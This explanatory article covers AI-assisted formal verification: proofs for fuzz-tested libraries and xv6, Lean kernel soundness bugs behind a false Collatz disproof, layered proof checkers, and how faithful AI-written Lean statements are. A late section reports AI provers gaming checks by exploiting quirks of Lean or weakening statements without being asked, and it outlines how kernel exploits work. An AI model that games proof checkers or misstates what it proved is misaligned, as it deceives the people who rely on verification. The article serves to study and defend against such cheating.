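The equation s = i² is true at the start, when s and i are both 0. Each pass changes s from i² to i² + 2i + 1, which is (i + 1)², and then raises i by 1, so s = i² is true again. The program only enters the loop if i < n, so i never exceeds n. When the loop stops, i equals n, so s = n².

The specification mentions only the final result, so someone has to think of the equation s = i². People also had to supply this kind of idea when they used Sledgehammer and a proof needed induction. In a real program, the invariant may have to describe every buffer and pointer. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the programming language Dafny automates much of verification, but its users still often have to write loop invariants, and few developers have learned the necessary logic.

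The result also depends on how the proof models integers. If s is a 32-bit unsigned integer, results of 2³² or more wrap around, so `square(65536)` returns 0 instead of 2³². The proof is still valid for integers of unlimited size, but a proof for 32-bit unsigned integers would need the extra condition that n is at most 65,535.

### The cost of seL4

The best-known proof about a program is for seL4, an operating system kernel. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of code. The proofs for CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, are eight times as long as the compiler.

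In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected language models to make such work much cheaper, and said he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

### From fuzz tests to theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project.

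The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. To fuzz a library, a developer writes a small test program that accepts any string of bytes and passes it to the library. Such a program is already close to a specification. The fuzzer tries as many inputs as it can, and the theorem covers all of them up to a size limit:

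```
For every input under 64 MB, the test program exits normally.
```

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) defines exiting normally as not crashing, violating memory safety (for instance, by reading past the end of a buffer) or failing an assertion, a check that developers put in the code. It counts 239 fuzz-test entry points in the 123 libraries. Fuzzing can't come close to the same coverage as a proof, because there are 2¹²⁸ different inputs of just 16 bytes, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

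The Russian technology site OpenNET reports that the project automatically converted the fuzz tests into formal specifications (*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026). Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of Rocq. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction.

Proofs about compiled code are long, but they don't rely on the compiler being correct. They also avoid the possible gap between code and a formal model of it, which Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss in *The proof is in the spec*. In one case, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize one of the company's software kits in Lean, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider the bugs real and the method useful, but point out that such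 proofs apply only to the model.

### How a failed proof reveals a bug

Suppose a library reads byte i of a buffer that is n bytes long. The proof has to show that i < n whenever the program reaches this instruction. If Claude can't show this, either it hasn't found the right invariant or some input makes i too large. If such an input exists, the theorem is false and no proof is possible until someone changes the code.

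Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them, according to OpenNET. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Where Claude had to patch a library to finish the proof, the theorem applies only to the patched version and offers no assurance to people still running the old one.

The fuzz tests that the libraries' developers had already written largely determined what the proofs cover. Reusing these tests made it possible to verify 123 libraries without writing each specification from scratch, but code that no test reaches has no proof. People don't have to read the 180 million lines of proof, but they must trust the definition of a normal exit, the conversion of tests into specifications, and the model of the RISC-V processor and Linux. The test programs are also single-threaded, so the proofs don't rule out errors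 that arise when several parts of a program run at once.

### What a no-crash proof leaves out

A program can avoid crashing and still be wrong. A decompressor that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy the theorem. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls behaviour that breaks a program's implicit rules a logic bug, and notes that such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

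To rule them out, a specification has to define the right answer. Claude proved a theorem of this stronger kind about the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel, showing that the code follows RFC 1950, the published description of the format. Few libraries have such a precise standard to prove against.

The choice of processor is another limit. RISC-V is easier to model than x86, but x86 is much more widely used, and a proof about a RISC-V program does not carry over to the same source code compiled for x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what may be the first published machine-checked proof that covers an x86 program running under Linux from start to finish. Experts guided the models in that project.

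### An operating system in Rocq

The closest recent counterpart to seL4 is a proof in Rocq about xv6, a small Unix-like operating system used in teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe how they verified it with Claude Code. Zeldovich also co-wrote Anthropic's post on the 123 libraries.

The main theorem describes what a user can see. If someone types `echo hello world`, the only output the system can produce is `hello world`, apart from certain listed errors such as a failure to start the program. The theorem also covers some other commands and files that must survive a restart. To prove it, Claude had to account for eight processor cores running at once, interrupts, and power cuts at any moment.

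The proof relies on separation logic, in which a proof about one function mentions only the memory that the function owns. Other code cannot change that memory, so the proof can ignore that code. Memory that several cores share has an invariant that every core must preserve. Claude could therefore work on one function at a time, much as LEAP works on one lemma at a time.

The xv6 proof took 102 days, including the development of the framework, and has 1.6 million lines, covering 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. That is about 240 lines of proof per line of code, ten times the ratio for seL4. The ratios are a poor way to compare effort, because agents wrote most of the xv6 proof and it goes down to individual steps within each machine instruction. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it, and one in the standard RISC-V model.

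People did much more here than in the Fermat run. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the framework in detail and helped design the intermediate specifications, and their prompts totaled about three times the length of their paper. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* had found that Claude Code could complete many proof steps but needed a human "project manager", which still describes the xv6 project well. One likely reason people did less in the Fermat run is that its agents had a published proof to follow.

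The theorem restricts what the system may output but does not require any output, so a system that froze forever would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can rule this out by running xv6 and typing the command. The theorem also does not guarantee that one process cannot read another's data.

### Writing the program and the proof together

In all of these projects the program already existed. In "vericoding", a language model receives a formal specification and writes both the program and the proof. This can be easier, because the model can choose a program that is simple to verify. Given the specification of `square`, it could write `n*n`, which needs no invariant.

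In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) tested models on 423 Lean specifications from a larger benchmark. The specifications cover data structures, algorithms, memory safety and the very-large-number arithmetic used in cryptography. The test program rejected any answer that contained `sorry`, a new axiom or a known way around Lean's checks.

| Method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini |
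|---|---|---|
| Five attempts, without reasoning or search | 24.6% | 0.0% |
| Agent with library search, 10 model calls | 60.3% | 36.6% |
| Agent with library search, 50 model calls | 95.0% | 57.0% |
| Tree search over partial proofs, 50 model calls | 67.8% | 49.6% |

The agent is similar to AxProverBase, but it keeps the whole conversation instead of short notes. Yao added reasoning, the continuing conversation and Mathlib search together, so the results do not show how much each contributed. In the first ten calls, GPT-5.4 made about five search queries for every proof it submitted.

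Progress on the 62 large-number problems was uneven. GPT-5.4 had solved 20 after 20 calls, 42 after 30, and 54 by the end. Yao suggests that the model may have stuck to its first strategy too long before trying a better one.

Tree search is a natural remedy, since it keeps several approaches open. AlphaProof uses numerical scores to choose which branch to follow. In Yao's first design, a parent agent makes this choice by reading reports from subagents. The parent gives each subagent different advice and up to five calls, and can adopt a promising partial proof as the new starting point. All these calls count towards the limit of 50.

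With GPT-5.4, this design solved far fewer problems than the plain agent and used more tokens on average (75,000 per problem, against 52,000). Over half of its successes came in the first round of subagents, before the parent had any reports to act on. Yao's other design branches on each subagent's full conversation, so a subagent can resume with its earlier work intact. It solved a wider range of medium-difficulty problems than the plain agent and used fewer tokens, but the plain agent was better on the hardest ones, which Yao attributes to the value of uninterrupted work on a single attempt.

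At 95%, the benchmark has little room left to measure improvement, and its tasks are far smaller than a library or an operating system. Language models translated 234 of the 423 specifications from other verification languages, and a solved problem shows only that the program meets the specification as written.

### lean-zip: bugs outside the proof

Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library written and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is, in simplified form,

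```
decompress (compress data) = data
```

for any data smaller than a gigabyte. This theorem covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, whereas an attacker would supply a file made some other way. Functions that left the data unchanged would satisfy it too, though lean-zip also has proofs about the compression method itself.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes, April 2026) describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code had been verified, then had Claude attack it. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, totaling 105 million runs. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which is good evidence that the verification worked, but it found two bugs elsewhere.

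One bug was in lean-zip's code for reading ZIP archives, about which the agents had proved nothing. The code uses the file size given in the archive's header without checking it. If the header of a 156-byte archive gives a size of several exabytes, lean-zip tries to reserve that much memory and crashes.

The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest unsigned 64-bit integer, the sum wraps around to 23. The program then tries to read up to n bytes into a 23-byte space. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, and a fix was pending when kirancodes wrote.

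The theorems about lean-zip are still true because they are about Lean definitions, and they assume that the runtime executes those definitions correctly. A proof about the compiled program would also have to cover the runtime, whose instructions are part of that program. But it would cover the archive reader only if someone had included the reader in the specification.

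## The false Collatz disproof: errors in the proof checker

The bugs in lean-zip were outside its proofs. A bug in Lean's kernel is more serious, because it can make Lean accept a proof of a false statement. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written in Lean with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and the independent checker nanoda accepted it.

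The Collatz conjecture is that repeating a simple procedure will eventually turn any positive whole number into 1. The procedure halves the number if it is even, and multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Extensive testing has found no exception.

Kumar's file used a kernel bug to prove `False`, from which any statement follows, so it did not contain a counterexample either. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of `False` and reported it. De Moura (2026) writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers had a fix within an hour. They released a corrected version the same day.

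### The missing check

The bug was in the kernel's treatment of inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to build their members. Here is a simplified example:

```
inductive Box (n : ℕ) (α : Type)
  | put : α → Box n α

inductive Tree
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Box 3 Tree → Tree
```

A `Box n α` holds one object of type α and has the number n as its label. A `Tree` is either a leaf or a node that contains another tree in a box. `Tree` is a "nested" inductive type because its definition places `Tree` inside another inductive type, `Box`.

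To process this definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, a special version of `Box` that holds only trees. This type omits the label 3 because the contents of the box don't depend on it. The kernel checked the auxiliary type but never the label, so it would accept the definition even if someone replaced the 3 with a meaningless expression. Kumar's file derived a contradiction from a definition of this kind.

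Ordinary Lean code cannot do this, because the part of Lean that translates source code for the kernel checks the label and reports an error. Kumar's file bypassed this check with a metaprogram, a program that runs while Lean compiles a file and can send definitions straight to the kernel.

nanoda did check the label, but the version that accepted the proof was a week old and had an unrelated bug. It did not fully check projections, which are expressions that extract one component of a structured object, such as the first coordinate of a point. A projection names the type of object it applies to, and nanoda did not verify the name. It would accept an expression that treated a point as a fraction and asked for its numerator. Kumar's proof put such an expression exactly where Lean's kernel did not look.

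Jeremy Chen had reported the bug in nanoda, whose developers had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report. According to de Moura, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of the kernel's.

### Other errors found in 2026

The Collatz bug was one of several that people found with AI that summer. A week earlier, Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's 2026 release notes for version 4.32.1. After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity and found six more programming mistakes. Lean's 2026 release notes for version 4.33.0 list three of the six as soundness bugs, which can let the kernel accept a false proof,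 and a fourth as a possible soundness bug.

The table lists the five confirmed soundness bugs. The last column covers comparator, the Lean tool that compares a theorem with a reference file, when Lean's own kernel is its only checker.

| What went wrong in the kernel | Found by | Could a false proof pass comparator? |
|---|---|---|
| It accepted variables with no definition inside some hidden values | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | No |
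| It did not check labels like the one on `Box` | Kumar, with AI assistance | Yes |
| An error in the system for dividing code into modules | OpenAI | No |
| It failed to recognize that some types may be propositions | OpenAI | Yes |
| User-chosen names could clash with its internal names | OpenAI | No |

De Moura reports that nanoda caught all of the mistakes OpenAI found.

An ordinary proof would not trigger any of these five bugs, because each requires a metaprogram. Tactics are metaprograms too, so a faulty tactic might conceivably send the kernel a malformed definition by accident. But turning that definition into a proof of something false takes several further steps that make sense only if the aim is to cheat. Accidental errors usually produce invalid proofs that the kernel rejects, as happened with a mistake in the `grind` tactic that version 4.33.0 also fixed.

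A 2026 bug in Rocq is more worrying for honest users. Rocq assigns types to levels called universes to prevent the kind of self-reference behind Russell's paradox, which concerns the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. A user can turn off universe checking inside one module, and Rocq should turn it on again when the module ends. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714*, an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, explains that the kernel kept a second copy of this setting and left it off, while Rocq told users who asked that the check was on. Someone who had turned it off for a legitimate reason could then have made a universe mistake later in the file without getting an error, though a complete proof of `False` would still take deliberate work.

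Some false proofs exploit bugs outside the kernel. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces it to a Lean function that extracts part of a piece of text. According to its logical definition, the function should return an empty text when asked for one byte at an astronomically large position, but its compiled version returned the whole text. The proof used both versions to show that an empty text equals a non-empty one. This required Lean to trust compiled code, which anyone can see by listing the theorem's axioms. Newer versions of Lean show an axiom with `native_decide` in its name, while older ones showed `Lean.trustCompiler`.

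### What each check rules out

The Lean Language Reference sets out a series of increasingly strict checks. Each one closes gaps that the previous ones leave open:

| Check | What it adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling the file | Lean reports no errors, and normally its kernel has accepted every proof | The proof may contain `sorry` or extra axioms, or a setting may have turned the kernel off |
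| Listing the axioms | Reveals any `sorry`, extra axiom or reliance on compiled code | The kernel may not have checked everything |
| Replay through the kernel | Sends every stored definition and proof through the kernel again | The theorem may differ from the one the source code appears to state |
| Comparator | Confirms that the theorem matches a trusted reference file and uses only permitted axioms | Lean's kernel may have a bug |
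| Independent checkers | Catch errors that only one implementation has | Every checker may have an error that the proof exploits, or the reference statement may be wrong |

The first three checks did not catch the Collatz bug. The security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) used it to prove that 0 = 1. The proof compiled with the strictest kernel settings, Lean reported that it depended on no axioms, and it passed a replay through the kernel. According to Lean's 2026 release notes for the corrected version, the bug could also get a false proof past comparator.

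Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* demonstrates the other gaps with seven small files, all of which compile. One is a genuine proof that 2 + 2 = 4, and the rest are deceptive. Listing the axioms exposes two of the deceptive files, and replay exposes one that skipped the kernel. The last three pass every automated check because they change the meaning of a symbol or definition, so only a person who reads the statement closely will notice.

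Comparator is useful because Lean is easy to modify. A metaprogram can redefine the word `theorem` itself, so a reader may see one statement while Lean proves another. It can also interfere with any checker that runs in the same process. Comparator therefore compiles the untrusted code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the computer. It then exports the definitions and proofs to a file that contains only data, which the checkers read without running the untrusted code.

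None of this helps if the reference statement is wrong. Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated the Goldbach conjecture in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, and all six kernels on the comparator website accepted a proof of the misstated version.

### Paulson's objection and de Moura's reply

Two days after Gopinathan's report, Paulson (2026) argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that the Collatz case revealed a weakness in Lean's design. He acknowledged that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though only a few.

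Lean builds a proof object for each theorem, the proof term that its kernel checks. Paulson considers these objects unnecessary. Isabelle and the HOL systems follow a method that Robin Milner developed half a century ago, in which "theorem" is a protected data type. Only the kernel's functions can create a value of this type, and each function applies one rule of logic. One function might take the theorems "A" and "A implies B" and return "B". Every theorem must come from these functions, so the system doesn't need to store its proof.

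Defenders of proof objects answer that a second program can check them. Paulson replies that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that had passed a proof assistant's own kernel. He compares keeping proof objects to towing a spare car everywhere on a trailer. In the Collatz case, both the kernel and the independent checker failed to reject the false proof.

His other complaint is that systems such as Lean and Rocq put too much in the kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types, while Isabelle constructs them from more basic principles. For example, one can define the even numbers as the smallest set that contains 0 and contains n + 2 whenever it contains n. Isabelle proves from the rules for sets that this set exists. The code that does this is outside the kernel, so a bug in it can make the construction fail but can't produce a false theorem.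 Paulson borrows Bertrand Russell's remark that postulating what one wants has the advantages of theft over honest toil, but he admits that Isabelle's approach takes far more work.

De Moura published his postmortem two days after Paulson's post. He stresses that the error was in Lean's implementation, not its logic. He also thinks the case supports independent checking, because Kumar's proof passed only because of two different bugs in two programs, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. This protection depends on users keeping every checker current.

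Some people had suggested preventing such attacks by restricting metaprogramming, which De Moura calls misguided. An attacker could also edit Lean's compiled files or change the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself, in its own process. Proof objects make this separation possible because a program can send them to a checker that has never run the attacker's code.

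Paulson's claim about second checkers now looks too strong. nanoda caught the mistakes that OpenAI's system found, and lean4lean's Reservoir page links to a list of kernel bugs the project has uncovered. These examples come from people testing or reimplementing the kernel, though, not from a false proof that someone had submitted as real.

His complaint about the size of the kernel is harder to answer. The Collatz bug and at least one of OpenAI's came from inductive types. Soon afterwards, Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean and had reviewed the Collatz fix, wrote a tool that does in Lean what Isabelle does. It builds any inductive type from five basic ones and proves that the result follows the usual rules. Lean's kernel still handles inductive types directly, but the tool is evidence that it may not need to.

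Adding more checkers also helps less against an attacker than against accidents. If two programs each miss one random error in a thousand, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a million. But an attacker who knows a bug in each program can try to design one proof that exploits both, as Kumar's did. By December 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of checkers, had 36 entries, which makes it much harder to construct a false proof that passes all of them. The checkers may still share bugs, though, if their developers copied the same code.

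### Checkers with their own proofs

A more thorough solution is to prove that the checker is correct. *Candle*, which Paulson recommends, is a verified version of HOL Light. For Lean, the longest-running effort is Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, a checker written in Lean so that people can use Lean to prove theorems about it. *Lean4Lean* (2024) introduced the project. In July 2026 the project's proof of consistency did not yet cover inductive types, which is why its developers had not found the bug that lean4lean shared with Lean's kernel. De Moura expects they would have found it when they reached that part.

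Breitner did not want to wait, so on 30 July he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify each step of its work in set theory. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that after a few weeks this version could check a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. His next checker, con-leche, comes with a general proof that it never accepts a false theorem, so it does not have to justify each step. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

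The proof interprets each Lean type as a set and each term of that type as a member of the set. The type ℕ becomes the set of natural numbers, and `False` becomes the empty set. The theorem states that this interpretation works for every collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts. So con-leche cannot accept a proof of `False`, because that proof would correspond to a member of the empty set, which has no members.

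The theorem therefore depends on set theory being consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Hales explains that translating this kind of type theory into set theory also requires "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sets so large that the usual axioms cannot prove they exist.

Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so the verification is partly circular. A kernel bug would undermine the result only if the proof happened to rely on it. That is unlikely, although an AI model wrote the proof. Other checkers can also test the proof.

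A larger gap is that con-leche is a compiled Lean program, and its proof covers the algorithm but not the compiler or the runtime. Both had errors in 2026. The Trail of Bits proof relied on compiled code that did not match its definition, and Claude had found a memory bug in the runtime while testing lean-zip.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes how Breitner reduced this risk. Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust, and then proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Con-ron uses a different compiler and runtime, so a false proof would have to exploit errors in both sets of tools to pass both checkers.

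Although verified, con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel. Since October 2026, Lean users have been able to run both verified checkers along with nanoda, lean4lean and the official kernel with one command, `lake check --paranoid`. De Moura warns that this method will not scale to the largest projects, one of which already exceeds 50 million lines.

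### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The new checkers had their first big test a month later, on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 17 million lines long. The hypothesis states that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, is a complex number with real part 1/2. The zeta function is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers.

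The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed more careful checking than the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had accepted Wiles's argument long before anyone formalized it, but they had no earlier proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If the Lean proof had relied on a bug in the proof checker, the hypothesis might have been false.

The mathematician Andrew Sutherland ran a series of checks with Claude Code on the day of the release. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports these results:

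| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 files | No errors |
| Listing the axioms | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Comparing the Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical, byte for byte |
| Replaying every file through Lean's kernel | All accepted |
| nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted after 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche on the exported proof | Accepted after 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
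| con-leche's comparison of the statements | All five main theorems match the reference file |
| lean4lean, file by file | All accepted, five of them only with a higher limit on computation |

Comparing the Mathlib files matters because the proof relies on Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis. A small change to that definition could have made the theorem easy to prove.

The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time stopped without accepting or rejecting the proof, because they did not support one of its inductive types. A newer version of con-leche supported that type. When Sutherland posted these results, the official kernel was still checking the exported proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes.

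The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities announced full confidence in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Their statement follows four questions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which Buzzard had published nine days earlier. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. Comparator and con-leche had confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers had accepted the exported proof.

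These checks make a false proof extremely unlikely. It would have to pass several checkers written in different programming languages, including two with proofs of their own, and all of them read a data file that could not interfere with them. The checks do not explain why the theorem is true, and in their statement, the communities look forward to mathematicians explaining the proof's new ideas.

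### Have AI agents cheated without being asked?

According to a comment on the post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, Kumar used the bug deliberately to publicize his company, which uses Candle. The Collatz proof is therefore not an example of an AI agent secretly cheating. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone had explicitly asked it to, and had seen "only publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky.

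The evidence on the other side is weak. Max points out that it is unclear whether all the kernel bugs OpenAI found came from a deliberate search. Its models might have discovered some during training, when they are rewarded for each proof that Lean accepts. De Moura's account of a specialized cybersecurity system suggests such a search but does not rule out discovery during training.

Milder forms of cheating do occur. On the Lean forum, Rute (2025) described AI-written proofs that exploit quirks of Lean to look more convincing than they are, for example by placing contradictory assumptions before the theorem. He called such cases rare so far. MerLean-Prover weakened a statement, without being asked, to make it provable. Neither trick requires a kernel bug, and a model that can pass a check by changing the statement would gain little from looking for one.

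Breitner's experience is reassuring, but he may not have seen every exploit. AI companies may not publish exploits that turn up in training, and a successful exploit might look like an ordinary proof. De Moura expects more attempts. Brossard quotes him as saying, "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether an AI-written proof will fool the experts within a year. To count, the proof must pass comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers must discuss it on the Lean forum, and nobody may detect its flaw for at least 48 hours. Max expects this to happen because training so often produces models that cheat. Thomas, who reviews metaprograms for Mathlib, also expects models to cheat but thinks people will catch them sooner. He argues that exploits tend to be fragile and that Lean offers many ways to inspect a proof. For example,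 the bad definition in the Collatz proof causes an error as soon as someone writes it out as ordinary Lean code.

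## OpenAI's 722 papers: whether the formal statement is the intended one

In Xena, Buzzard gives an example of a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false. Here is an equivalent version:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → ¬ ∃ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n = c^n
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all". Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. The version that Anthropic's models proved avoids this by assuming that a, b and c are greater than 0.

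Lean compiles the definition anyway, because a false statement is still a meaningful one. As Buzzard points out, no proof of it would compile. But a disproof would:

```
theorem fermat_is_false : ¬ Fermat := by
  intro h
  exact h 3 (le_refl 3) ⟨0, 0, 0, by norm_num⟩
```

This proof is correct, so it would pass every automatic check if the reference file contained the same definition, as the misstated Goldbach conjecture did. Someone who read only the names would conclude that Fermat's Last Theorem is false.

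### True statements with the wrong meaning

A mistake can also turn a hard theorem into an easy one. Friedman's article in Proofs and Prompts states the irrationality of √2 as the claim that no rational number q satisfies q · q = 2. Suppose that someone writes the fraction with natural numbers instead:

```
¬ ∃ m n : ℕ, (m / n)^2 = 2
```

This statement is weaker than the theorem it resembles, because Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so 7 / 5 equals 1. The value of m / n is therefore always a whole number, and the statement means only that no whole number has the square 2. That is true and easy to prove, but it doesn't rule out a fraction whose square is 2.

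A formal statement is faithful if it means the same as the informal theorem. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPROVER*, require it to state exactly the same theorem under the same definitions, with no added assumptions and no missing conditions. Lean cannot check this because the original is in ordinary language, so a person or a language model has to compare the two.

### What OpenAI released

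On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the release includes Lean formalizations of "many of the proofs" and that more will follow. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

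Published counts of the Lean proofs differ. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reports that Lean had checked the main result of 162 papers, or 22%. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%. Buzzard writes that "around 45%" of the 722 papers (about 325) came with some Lean code, but also that 290 theorems did (40% of 722).

The most likely explanation is that the higher percentages refer to problems, not papers. OpenAI's repository groups the papers into 372 families, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of it, applies the label "Lean" to a whole family. If the 162 are families, they make up 44% of the 372, close to both higher figures. The family on the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science, has one Lean label for at least four papers, so a reader can't tell from the label which of them the code covers.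 OpenAI may also have added formalizations between the first counts and Buzzard's, five weeks later.

By Buzzard's count, the Lean code for about 38 of the 290 theorems does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. It seems to Buzzard that the company released the papers before some of the formalizations were complete and included whatever it had. If the 290 theorems come from separate papers, about 252 papers, or 35% of the release, have Lean code for their main theorem.

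OpenAI had been more systematic two months earlier, when its model formalized all ten arguments in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that the repository listed which Lean theorem corresponded to each main result. This makes it much easier to compare the formal statements with the intended ones, but the listed review status was "agent-reviewed", so a person still had to read the statements.

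### Lech's conjecture and Corollary 5.4

Paper 194 in the October release claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960. The conjecture is about local rings, which describe a geometric object near a single point. The multiplicity e(R) of a local ring R measures how far the point is from being smooth. It is 1 at a smooth point and 2 at a point where a curve crosses itself once. Lech conjectured that if S is a flat extension of R, meaning roughly that S varies evenly over R, then

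```
e(R) ≤ e(S)
```

Mathematicians had proved this only in special cases. The paper claims it with no restriction on the dimension or the kind of numbers involved.

To know what Lean has checked, a reader must compare the main theorem in the paper with the statement in the accompanying Lean file. Buzzard reports that the headline theorem in the Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. He calls this an impressive achievement, but it is not Lech's conjecture. The general result still depends on an argument that no proof assistant has checked.

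Comparator would not reveal the gap. The Lean file is in the `ComparatorChallenges` folder, and noze explains that the folder of that name in the August release held the statements for comparator to use. If OpenAI's reference file states Corollary 5.4, comparator confirms only that the Lean proof proves that corollary.

The mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a conjecture connecting topology with algebra, has the same problem.

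Other statements in the release are much easier to check. One paper proves that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. For the zeta function alone, the claim fits on one line:

```
∀ s : ℂ, 7/8 < s.re → riemannZeta s ≠ 0
```

Here ℂ is the set of complex numbers and `s.re` is the real part of s. The actual statement is nine lines long and also covers a family of related functions. Leech and colleagues see little room for cheating in it, because it uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function. A careful reader still has to know how Mathlib treats s = 1, where the zeta function is infinite. Every Lean function must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib sets the zeta function to about −0.98 there. If that value were 0, the line above would be false.

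A Lean proof may also cover the most important claim but not the rest. In December 2026, OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which states that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is equivalent to the standard sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample. One is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the papers also claim infinitely many, which the Lean proof does not establish.

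The early record slightly favours the papers with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. But four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November, Buzzard wrote that many of the statements were still unconfirmed, although he had no reason to expect failures.

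### Statements that depend on thousands of lines

Comparing statements is harder when Mathlib lacks the definitions they need. The Hodge conjecture is about spaces defined by polynomial equations. Roughly, it predicts which features of such a space's shape come from smaller spaces inside it that are also defined by polynomials. Stating it requires the cycle class map, which assigns to each smaller space the feature it represents, and Mathlib does not have this map.

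Buzzard describes a proposed Lean statement of the conjecture for Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures. The statement relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions and supporting proofs on top of Mathlib. An error in any definition could change the meaning of the conjecture without changing the wording of its final statement.

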